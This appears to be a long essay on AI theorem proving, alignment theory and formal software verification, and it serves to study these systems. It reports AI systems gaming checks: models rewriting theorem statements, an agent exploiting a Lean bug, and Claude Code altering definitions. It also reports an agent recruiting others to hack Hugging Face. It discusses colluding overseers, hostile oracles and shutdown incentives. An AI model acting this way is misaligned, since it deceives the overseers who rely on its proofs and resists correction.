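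Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a similar case from quantum computing. OpenAI's proof started where his earlier paper had stopped and overcame its limitations with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew. He found the published reasoning "interesting but opaque" because the key step appears as a leap of intuition, which makes it hard to tell whether the model invented the step or reproduced something similar.

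OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function, was much harder. The main task was to show that the positive and negative terms in a certain sum nearly cancel. The model placed the sum in a large family of related sums. Some of these are nearly identical to the original, so a bound on the family's average size also bounds the original. The model then used a theory from 1977 to convert the family into another one, for which mathematicians already had a strong bound.

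Alex Kontorovich said of the proof that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Yet the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (2026) that the proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest search for new ideas so far, covering 38 of the 372 families of results in the October release. Claude Fable 5.1 read the proofs, usually picked out up to three devices in each family, and looked for earlier versions of them. It found no earlier use of the 1977 theory for the purpose it serves in the quasi-Riemann proof, and classed the proof's design as a combination of known parts that leans towards new.

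Some of the other devices look more original. One manuscript proves that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Earlier progress had relied on large finite networks of points. The model instead showed that if any such colouring exists, a much better-behaved one does too, then ruled that one out with the help of a network of only seven points. More often, the proofs applied an established theorem in a distant field. For example, a 2009 result on how imperfect randomness can fool simple circuits helped settle a question about the prime factors of nearby numbers.

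Xie found no new foundational theory, no new kind of object comparable to the great inventions of modern algebraic geometry, and no new conjecture. This is the best evidence available on the October results, but it is provisional. An AI made the first judgements of novelty, in some cases without a fresh literature search. The manuscripts also sometimes fail to cite the closest earlier work, so some devices labelled "new" may turn out to be old. For example, one manuscript on electrically charged particles never cites a work that appears six times in the summary of the model's reasoning. Xie's finding may also understate what the model can do, because OpenAI asked it to solve given problems, which gave it little reason to develop a theory.

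The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest candidate for something newer. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's argument for function fields, combined with some simple new ideas from Fourier analysis. Those ideas suggested using a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude's contribution was the length of the chain. It proposed about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a million lifts when X is a trillion.

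The tools are mostly familiar to specialists. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists components such as theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, which people developed long before. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was conceptual theory-building and how much came from existing techniques.

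Newer expositions make it clearer where the proof might contain a new concept. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation that leaves one bound unproved. The derivation needs the weighted sum over primes only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), and uses known tools to convert a limit on that sum into the hypothesis. Holtz restates the remaining bound, which concerns the theta lifts, in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Restating an estimate this way often makes it easier to understand. If the proof contains a new concept, it is probably in the argument for that bound.

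### How the sceptics' claims have held up

In February 2026, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he hadn't seen "any plausible example" of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). That was reasonable at the time, but Claude's very long chain of theta lifts now looks like a plausible example of a new idea, although the main source for this, Alpöge, works for the company that makes Claude. There is no equally good example of a new concept.

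Schneier made a more detailed case in August, arguing that AI results were either counterexamples or applications of existing techniques that experts didn't know or hadn't thought of using. He also argued that no AI had developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. The October release weakened the first claim, because some of the devices that Xie found seem to go beyond known techniques. The second claim has held up better, since it is consistent with Xie's survey and the Riemann proof hasn't clearly refuted it. Schneier predicted that AI would do this kind of mathematics "sooner rather than later".

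In October, Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI", in a remark quoted by Zvi. The proof followed within weeks, so either AI was more inventive than Tao thought or the problem needed less invention than he thought. We can't tell which from the proof alone.

Since the Riemann proof, some sceptics have focused less on whether AI can answer mathematical questions and more on whether it can ask them. A mathematician with 45 years' experience argues in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that current AI probably couldn't have invented compressed sensing by itself. Compressed sensing lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements, and inventing it meant asking whether so few could ever be enough, when at first it seemed impossible. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because today's models were all trained on text about compressed sensing.

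Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about risks from advanced AI, distinguishes proving something new from inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He thinks much of mathematics is "algebraic", meaning that once the right concepts exist, a system can make progress by working through their consequences, which AI is good at. He therefore considers new theorems only weak evidence of general intelligence. He would be surprised if mathematicians began taking many concepts from AI systems' reasoning and using them in further theory, but he allows that even this might be easier than it looks. He has suggested a harder test, in which a system starts with very little human mathematics and reinvents most of the standard definitions. The homology experiment, with its carefully chosen inputs and two target ideas, falls far short of this test.

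The distinction between "recombining" and "inventing" is useful, partly because it predates the major results of autumn 2026 and remains clear in light of them. But the two may not be different abilities. The idea of a group also came from noticing what existing examples had in common, and Schneier grants that recognising an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. A group differs from a clever trick because people could take the definition out of its original setting and use it elsewhere.

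### What would count as success

Mathematicians are already reusing AI-generated results. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (October 2026) studies number systems similar to the Gaussian integers. The class number measures how badly unique factorization into primes fails in such a system, and it is 1 when factorization is unique. The paper relies on a theorem from an OpenAI model and uses parts of its Lean code unmodified. The author chose the problem and the strategy, and Claude worked out the explicit form of the argument. Building on an earlier result in this way doesn't require a new concept.

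Reuse of a method is a stronger sign that it contains a useful concept. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the progress by a more intuitive route and went further. He compared Claude to big machines that extract a treasure from an archaeological site, where people would dig carefully to learn how it came to be there. In such a case, the useful concept may come from the person who reworks the proof.

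A lemma from the October release helped prove that certain circuits with three layers of gates must be very large. Xie reused the lemma to obtain a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. The full proof is to appear in a separate paper, so other specialists still have to judge it.

A clear success would be an AI-made definition that mathematicians with no stake in the system use on problems the system was never given. The definition should also extend what they can do, for example by making a theorem easier to prove or letting them ask a question they couldn't state before. The refactorable numbers fail this test because they led to little beyond facts about the numbers themselves. Counting citations or Mathlib imports would help find candidates, but the counts would have to separate use by people from use by AI systems, which now also write papers and code.

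Researchers could also test definitions more directly by giving one group of mathematicians an AI-made definition and another group only the theorem it came from, then seeing which group solves more new problems. This test would take months and would favour concepts that prove useful quickly, which the zeta function didn't. As of early December 2026, the October release is two months old and the Riemann proof two weeks old, so the fact that mathematicians haven't adopted a definition from either is only weak evidence that they contain none worth adopting.

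## Could a near-superhuman theorem prover speed up AI alignment theory?

AI systems are currently better at proving theorems than at inventing concepts, so they should help most in a field that already has its concepts and needs only proofs. Some researchers hope alignment theory can become such a field. Alignment theory uses mathematics to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. It includes questions such as whether an AI system would let people switch it off, or whether two AI systems would collude against the people who oversee them.

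### A prover that nobody has to trust

A proof oracle is an idealised system that takes a formal statement and returns a checkable proof, a disproof or no answer. It is attractive for alignment because the oracle doesn't have to be aligned. Suppose a company suspects that its most capable AI system deceives people. It couldn't safely follow that system's advice on building a safer successor, because the advice might be sabotage that nobody can recognise. But if the system returns a Lean proof, Lean's kernel can check it like any other. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that people can validate a proof whether or not the system that wrote it is aligned.

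*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that training rewards. There is no gap when a theorem is stated precisely and the checker is sound, because the checker rewards valid proofs, which are what people wanted.

An untrusted prover could still alter the statement it was asked to prove. *QED* (2026), a paper on an open-source proving system, reports that models change problem statements to make them easier, so the system compares statements word by word. A prover could also exploit a bug in the proof checker. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI agent used one bug in Lean to prove a contradiction in two ways before the developers fixed it. Comparator and independent kernels are good defences against both kinds of cheating.

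An oracle that withholds inconvenient proofs is harder to defend against, because an honest oracle also returns nothing when a problem is too hard. A hostile oracle could therefore steer research by choosing which questions to answer, even if everything it proved were true.

### The forecast of a second chance

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an undergraduate's post on the forum LessWrong from around the turn of 2025, predicted that models would be able to write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months, because a proof checker gives a clean training signal. It expected theoretical work to then speed up more than any other kind of alignment research. AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the IMO the summer before, and OpenAI had just announced o3, which did far better than its predecessors on a hard mathematics benchmark.

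The forecast assumed that AI skills would improve unevenly. For a time, researchers would be able to consult the equivalent of a brilliant mathematician on demand, but AI systems would still be comparatively poor at long-term planning. The bottleneck would then be posing good problems rather than solving them.

The author thought the field had two or three months to prepare. In the author's view, researchers should agree on formal definitions of what they study, and each should write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions so that they wouldn't spend the first weeks deciding what to ask. The author also insisted on formal proofs, because most models at the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't complete.

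When a reader asked what the question bank looked like so far, the author replied that it didn't exist because there was no language for asking the questions. After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author had found that nobody had formalized most of the necessary objects, such as probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria (situations in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone). A project to formalize them soon grew too big for one student to continue after winter break.

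### Did the window open?

AI became extraordinarily good at proofs, but more slowly than the post predicted. The predicted two or three months ended in spring 2025, before AI systems had solved five of the six problems at an IMO. They began to settle famous research problems only in May 2026.

The post was less accurate about planning. A common measure of how well AI systems work on their own is the length of the software tasks they complete about half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and reached about sixteen hours in May 2026, the month of the unit distance result. Levine also describes an incident in July in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they took it up.

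Settling a conjecture that experts had failed to settle for 80 years is much more impressive than doing sixteen hours of software work. In that sense AI has advanced further in mathematics than in other skills, though no common scale exists for comparing them. But the strongest provers, such as Meta's h1, are general agents that can work on a single proof for days. The hypothetical system in the post was a brilliant mathematician that couldn't plan, and none of the best provers now fits that description. People therefore have more reason to demand formal proofs from these systems and less reason to assume that running them is safe.

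Theory doesn't seem to have had a head start over experiments either. *Sequent*, the founding announcement of a nonprofit of the same name, dates the rapid improvement in coding agents to late 2025 and says automated experiments have been feasible since then. The progress in research mathematics came a few months later. Anthropic has had AI agents search, without using proofs, for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in trained models. For deception, the failure it presents in most detail, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

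### Were the questions ready?

Mathematicians did have question banks, including Bloom's list of Erdős problems and DeepMind's collection of formal statements, and could run each stronger model on all the questions in a bank. In one of Adamczewski's tests, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100 open conjectures about integer sequences, with spending capped at $200 per conjecture.

Alignment theory had nothing comparable. In July 2025, half a year after the forecast, Kumar was still asking a mailing list for problems to present at a conference (*contributing to an open problems list*, 2025). The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had sent some, and the organisers hoped for more on formal verification.

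A large bank of questions appeared only in September 2026, when the mathematician Lionel Levine released a repository called MAIS (Math for AI Safety) to accompany his survey. In the forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he explains that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing the survey. So by the time alignment theory had a question bank as large as the forecast called for, AI systems could write it themselves. Being able to generate many questions this way doesn't make it easy to tell which ones matter for safety.

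Researchers have also written formal definitions piecemeal. Before the forecast, Irving (2023) had shown that the work was possible in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, which formalized a theorem about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides between them. He called the theorem fairly simple, and thought having the basic setting in Lean would be useful for later results.

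*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalized a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern from economics. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the agent chooses as if maximizing the average of some numerical score, called its utility. The paper presents this as a foundation for alignment, with provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes. This overstates the result, because the axioms require only that preferences be consistent. An AI system that preferred catastrophe could satisfy all four, and any bound on catastrophe depends on a correct definition of catastrophe.

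The student's original obstacle, the labour of formalizing known objects, has nearly disappeared. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took Claude agents eleven days, and people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line goal. AI systems write everything in *Tau Ceti*, an experimental library from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, while people direct and review the plans. A similar project could formalize Nash equilibria and probabilistic networks.

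However, the Fermat project had an advantage that alignment theory lacks. Its agents wrote many intermediate definitions, but a mistake in one couldn't change the meaning of the final theorem, which depended only on Mathlib's definitions. In alignment theory, the new definitions appear in the final theorem, so somebody has to review them all.

### Two programs that read each other's code

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is the best example so far of AI-assisted proof in alignment theory. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In open-source game theory, the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. Cooperation isn't always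 good. If two AI systems are meant to report each other's misbehaviour, "cooperation" means that both keep quiet.

One such program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some length k and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The usual version states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can prove P.

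CupodBot does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the match between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a short argument. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot gives CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects, so the bots' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

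This argument works only if swapping the two actions never changes the length of a proof, and Duclaux and colleagues defined their proof system to ensure this. They represent the actions by the numbers 0 and 1 without fixing which action gets which number. If the system fixed the numbers, swapping the actions might make a proof longer, and the argument would need repair.

The division of labour was close to the one the forecast recommended. People wrote the definitions and theorem statements, and Claude agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. A reader who trusts the underlying logic library has to examine only ten definitions. The team also answered several other questions from the 2022 paper and refuted one of its examples.

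Some matches remain undecided, such as DupocBot against a program that defects against CupodBot but cooperates with everyone else. This opponent searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, and cooperates with DupocBot because the search fails. To prove that this opponent will cooperate, DupocBot must prove that the search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within DupocBot's own length limit. Levine's first open problem is to determine how much longer the proof guaranteed by Löb's theorem can be than the proof you start from. A strong prover might settle both questions.

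Results like these are still far from real AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs and varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. At one setting, every population defected when transparency was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every population cooperated fully at 0.48. If something similar held for language models, it would be wise to limit what AI overseers know about one another. But the sharp threshold may only occur in a small set of toy programs, and the team acknowledges the gap between these and large neural networks.

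### Corrigibility and the property that escaped

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues tried to state this formally for an agent that has a shutdown button and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent usually has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, because it can achieve little once it is off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the conditions that Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function to meet. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any helpers or successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

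One proposal, which goes back to Stuart Armstrong in 2010, is utility indifference. It compensates the agent for being shut down. In its simplest form, the agent takes an action, after which somebody presses the button with probability p. Let N be the utility the agent can expect if nobody presses it, and S the utility it can expect if somebody does. The compensation is N − S, and the agent receives it only after a press. Its expected utility is then

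(1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N

The probability p has disappeared, so for a given N the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. Lean can prove this in one line:

```
theorem indifference (p N S : ℝ) :
    (1 - p) * N + p * (S + (N - S)) = N := by ring
```

S has disappeared as well, so the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on how well a shutdown would go, and the result doesn't mean that the agent will cooperate with shutdown. Suppose the agent can build a helper program, and leaving out the helper's off switch raises N from 99 to 100. If somebody later presses the button, the agent stops but the helper keeps running. We can count that as a disaster by setting S to −1,000 instead of 0. The compensation then rises from 99 to 1,100, which exactly cancels the penalty, so the agent still builds the helper without a switch.

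N is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent may also be able to raise it by influencing which cases those are. Suppose a project has an even chance of being worth 100 or 0, so that N is 50. If the agent arranges for somebody to press the button whenever the project fails, only the successes remain in the average and N becomes 100, which gives the agent an incentive to get itself shut down.

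| Intended condition | Does utility indifference secure it? |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down after a press | Yes, if S rewards shutting down |
| No incentive to prevent a press | Only if preventing one leaves N unchanged |
| No incentive to cause a press | Only if causing one leaves N unchanged |
| Helpers and successors obey the button | No |
| It otherwise pursues its normal goal | Partly, since it plans as if nobody will press the button |

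*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise finds that indifference fails to ensure "inheritance", the condition on helpers and successors. Soares and colleagues had already concluded that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all their conditions. A proof oracle would have confirmed the equation instantly without revealing any of this. It could also have found the helper counterexample almost instantly if given a formal version of the inheritance condition, but somebody had to think of that condition first.

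Later proposals move the difficulty elsewhere. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps safety rewards separate from the task reward and proves that the safety rewards dominate even when the system estimates them imperfectly. This still leaves the task of learning accurate measures of those rewards from data, which is a large part of the original problem.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving the AI system the goal of being shut down, an approach that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed environments, and can press its shutdown button if it breaks out of the inner one, so a breakout would warn people before the system could escape completely. The paper sketches a theorem that people following this plan will never create an AI system with dangerous capabilities. The theorem assumes that people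 anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the inner sandbox, that capabilities don't jump suddenly, that the system really pursues the goal it was given, and that people stop building stronger systems after a warning. Stating these assumptions openly is useful, but a prover can't establish any of them.

### Which theorem should anyone ask for?

Many researchers doubt that alignment theory has enough well-posed questions for a theorem prover to answer. One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks many of alignment theory's problems are either ill-defined or too hard, partly because theorems about arbitrary programs are difficult to prove. A working mathematician in the thread agrees. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further and doubts that anyone can point newcomers to the parts of the alignment problem that matter.

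A good example of an ill-defined problem is how a program should reason about actions it won't take. To choose well, it seems to need to know what would happen if it chose differently. But the program's code already determines its choice, so this amounts to asking what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so an oracle could give valid proofs both that the other action leads to paradise and that it leads to disaster, which wouldn't help the program choose. Researchers need a new notion of "what would follow", but they don't yet agree on the properties it should have.

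Even people who want to formalize the field accept much of this objection. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a grant application for $7,000 to $30,000, says that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that there is no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. The founders of Sequent, who hope to raise $100–150 million, write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best researchers.

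The definitions also have to fit the world. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the branch of alignment theory that studies what agents are, describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon mathematically. We may still learn little from a correct theorem in this field if real AI systems don't resemble the agents it describes.

Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that does connect behaviour with what an agent must know. They proved that if an agent makes nearly the best choices across many altered versions of its environment, you can recover an approximately correct model of cause and effect from its choices. For example, you can vary the chance that a patient has one disease rather than another and see when the agent switches treatments. The switching point shows how effective the agent takes each treatment to be. But you need to know the agent's goal already, which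 is often what safety researchers most want to discover. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goal and model would produce the same choices.

### What cheap proofs can do for bad definitions

The best reply is that finding good definitions usually involves trying many bad ones, and a strong prover makes each trial faster. A researcher could write ten versions of "corrigible", list the consequences each should have, and ask the prover to prove or refute them overnight. A refuted consequence exposes a flaw in the definition or in the researcher's intuition. The example that Duclaux and colleagues refuted had been in the literature for four years, so alignment theory contains errors that this method can find.

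The founders of Sequent have a similar plan, on a larger scale. They want to use theory and experiments separately to filter ideas that AI systems propose, and they write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They don't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe. Their theories will be simplified, so an experiment could increase their confidence even when they have a formal proof. They also warn that automation may not work in time, because mistakes of judgement are hard to catch.

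But the oracle can only test the consequences that people, or other AI systems, think to write down. Once Soares and colleagues had listed their five conditions, it would have been enough to reject utility indifference, but it wouldn't have supplied any condition they had overlooked. Language models can suggest more conditions, just as they suggested open problems for Levine, and the suggestions can be useful even if most are poor.

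Another reply is that people don't have to understand the proofs. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that formal methods let human oversight scale, because a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. His example of a short statement with a very long proof is Fermat's Last Theorem. He believes most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. But he considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

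Miranda's argument works well for the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, where ten definitions support 159,000 lines. It would work less well for a theorem about a trained AI system that advises people. The theorem's statement would need to describe the system, the people and what counts as good advice, so it could be very long and contain many assumptions that are hard to judge.

To protect the part that people have to read, the grant application suggests that a person write the definitions and theorem statements without AI help, along with small lemmas that test the definitions, and leave the proofs as `sorry`. AI systems then fill in the proofs, and comparator confirms that they haven't changed the statements. The applicant suggests this precaution because they have seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. If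 there is time, the project would also measure how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations, with and without AI help.

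## How much safety does proof bring to software?

Unlike alignment theory, software verification has an exact object to study, the program's code. Computer scientists have proved programs correct for decades, but the proofs took so much effort that they mostly reserved them for small, critical programs. AI has made that effort much smaller. The gain in safety depends on which properties people prove and how much of the system the proofs cover.

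### How a proof can cover every input

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  var i: nat := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires twice the result to equal n(n + 1) for every n. Dafny can't run the loop for every n, so it relies on the two `invariant` lines, which state facts that must hold before and after each pass.

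Before the first pass, i and s are both 0, so 2s = i(i + 1). If this equation holds at the start of a pass, it also holds at the end, because the pass adds i + 1 to s, so 2s becomes i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2), which is the same formula for the new value of i. The loop ends because n − i shrinks on every pass. It ends only when i is no longer below n, and i never exceeds n, so at the end i = n and 2s = n(n + 1).

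Dafny checks each of these steps with an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many kinds of logical formulas, but someone usually has to supply the invariants. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes annotations like these as a barrier for most developers, who have never studied the logic behind them. Language models can now write many of these annotations.

### What the proof takes for granted

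Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit. If a programmer copies `Sum` into a language whose whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 4,294,967,295, the copy returns 705,082,704 for n = 100,000 instead of 5,000,050,000. The theorem still holds for the Dafny program, but it doesn't cover the copy.

A program also depends on a compiler to turn it into machine code, a processor to run that code, and libraries and an operating system that other people wrote. Verification projects differ in how much of this they cover:

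| The theorem is about | Example | Left to trust, besides the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| C source code | seL4, an operating-system kernel, in 2009 | The compiler and some hand-written assembly code |
| A program written in Lean | lean-zip | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| A Lean translation of Rust code | SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library | The translator and the Rust compiler |
| A Lean model that sits beside the Rust code | Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules | Tests that compare the model with the code |
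| Machine code | Signal's encryption library | A formal model of the processor |

Cedar's developers run about 100 million random tests every night to compare the model with the production code, according to de Moura. This doesn't prove that the two agree, but a difference would have to be rare to escape so many tests.

Proving a theorem about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it adds a description of the processor that somebody has to get right. The Ethereum Foundation, in an account of one such project, lists what its proofs rely on. The list includes an official model of the RISC-V processor design, the tools that translate this model and the code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves. (A bug in the proof checker could also let a false theorem through, though independent checkers make that unlikely.)

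### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The usual benchmark for how much work it takes to prove software correct is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009, its developers announced a proof that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. That comes to about two lines of verified code per person per working day.

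This kind of effort can make software more secure. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded a helicopter's flight computer with software it had developed using formal methods, then invited expert hackers to take it over. They failed, although people with that kind of access almost always succeed. But few projects could devote 20 person-years to a program of this size.

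AI has sped up verification by very different amounts in different projects. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, worked with Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that stops programs from misusing references to data. De Moura reports that this took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is perhaps four or five times faster. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas. The verification company Theorem claims a 350-fold saving in labor for translating the 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. That took two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, but the textbook already contained the worked-out mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, where a similar job had taken three specialists five months.

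Most of the comparisons come from people who build or sell these tools, and some compare a real project with a guess about how long it would otherwise have taken. Even so, proof clearly takes less effort than it used to, and the larger projects of autumn 2026 would hardly have been possible without that change.

### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI systems could do vericoding, which means writing both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that the output contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the input values.

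The collection has 12,504 specifications, of which nearly 10,900 passed quality checks. Nine models were each usually given five attempts at each problem, and they received error messages between attempts. The table leaves out 4,006 Lean problems that Bursuc and colleagues scored separately because the specifications for those problems were weaker.

| Language | Problems | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
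|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,166 | GPT-5: 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5: 17.9% | 26.8% |

Proofs in Verus have to account for the limits on number size that break the copy of `Sum`, which probably explains part of Verus's lower score. In Lean, the model has to write tactics for steps that Dafny's solver can often do by itself. *AlgoVeri* (2026) calls this a "search barrier", as opposed to the "syntax barrier" of Dafny and Verus. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen plenty of mathematics in Lean during training but little program verification.

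These scores are from 2025 and were already rising fast. On an older test, where the model only has to get an existing program verified in Dafny, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. Later agents do much better at Lean too. ScienceToStartup summarises a May 2026 test in which Claude Code achieved high success rates on CLEVER, a set of Lean problems that require a system to write the specification, the program and the proof. In Bursuc's tests, all nine models together had solved only 8.1% of the problems taken from that set, even though they were given the specifications.

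However, most vericoding problems need fewer than 100 lines of code. Real libraries are far bigger and usually have no formal specification.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem found a way to avoid writing most of those specifications, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for many open-source libraries, so Claude turned them into formal specifications. This changed the question from whether any of the tested inputs caused a crash to whether any possible input could.

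Claude proved that, for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody could review that much by hand, so the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs.

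In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the theorem false. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes several bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer is very unlikely to reach that combination, because it can test more inputs when they are small. Another bug let a program bypass a restriction on which files it could load.

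However, the guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on Intel or Arm chips, where the machine code is different, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to those versions, though the bug fixes help everyone. Each proof also covers only what its fuzz test exercises, and a library may have functions that no test calls.

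"Doesn't crash" is also a weak requirement. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would meet it. The property is still worth having, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a computer. The same specification also works for almost any program, so people need to get it right only once.

In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind aimed for much stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), they verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, again in machine code. One theorem concerns forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. No general-purpose specification covers such a property, so the team had to define what an attacker can do and what counts as a secret, and connect those definitions to individual processor instructions.

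The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which is 0.4% as many. That ratio is impressive, but 26,000 lines is still the length of several books, and a mistake in them could matter more than any mistake in the other 6.5 million. The theorems also cover only the library, not the rest of the app, the phone, or a user who sends a secret to the wrong person.

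### Two faults in lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library, in early 2026. Its main theorem, with shorter names, is:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

This is the guarantee that decompression recovers the original data, which a program that compresses nothing would also meet.

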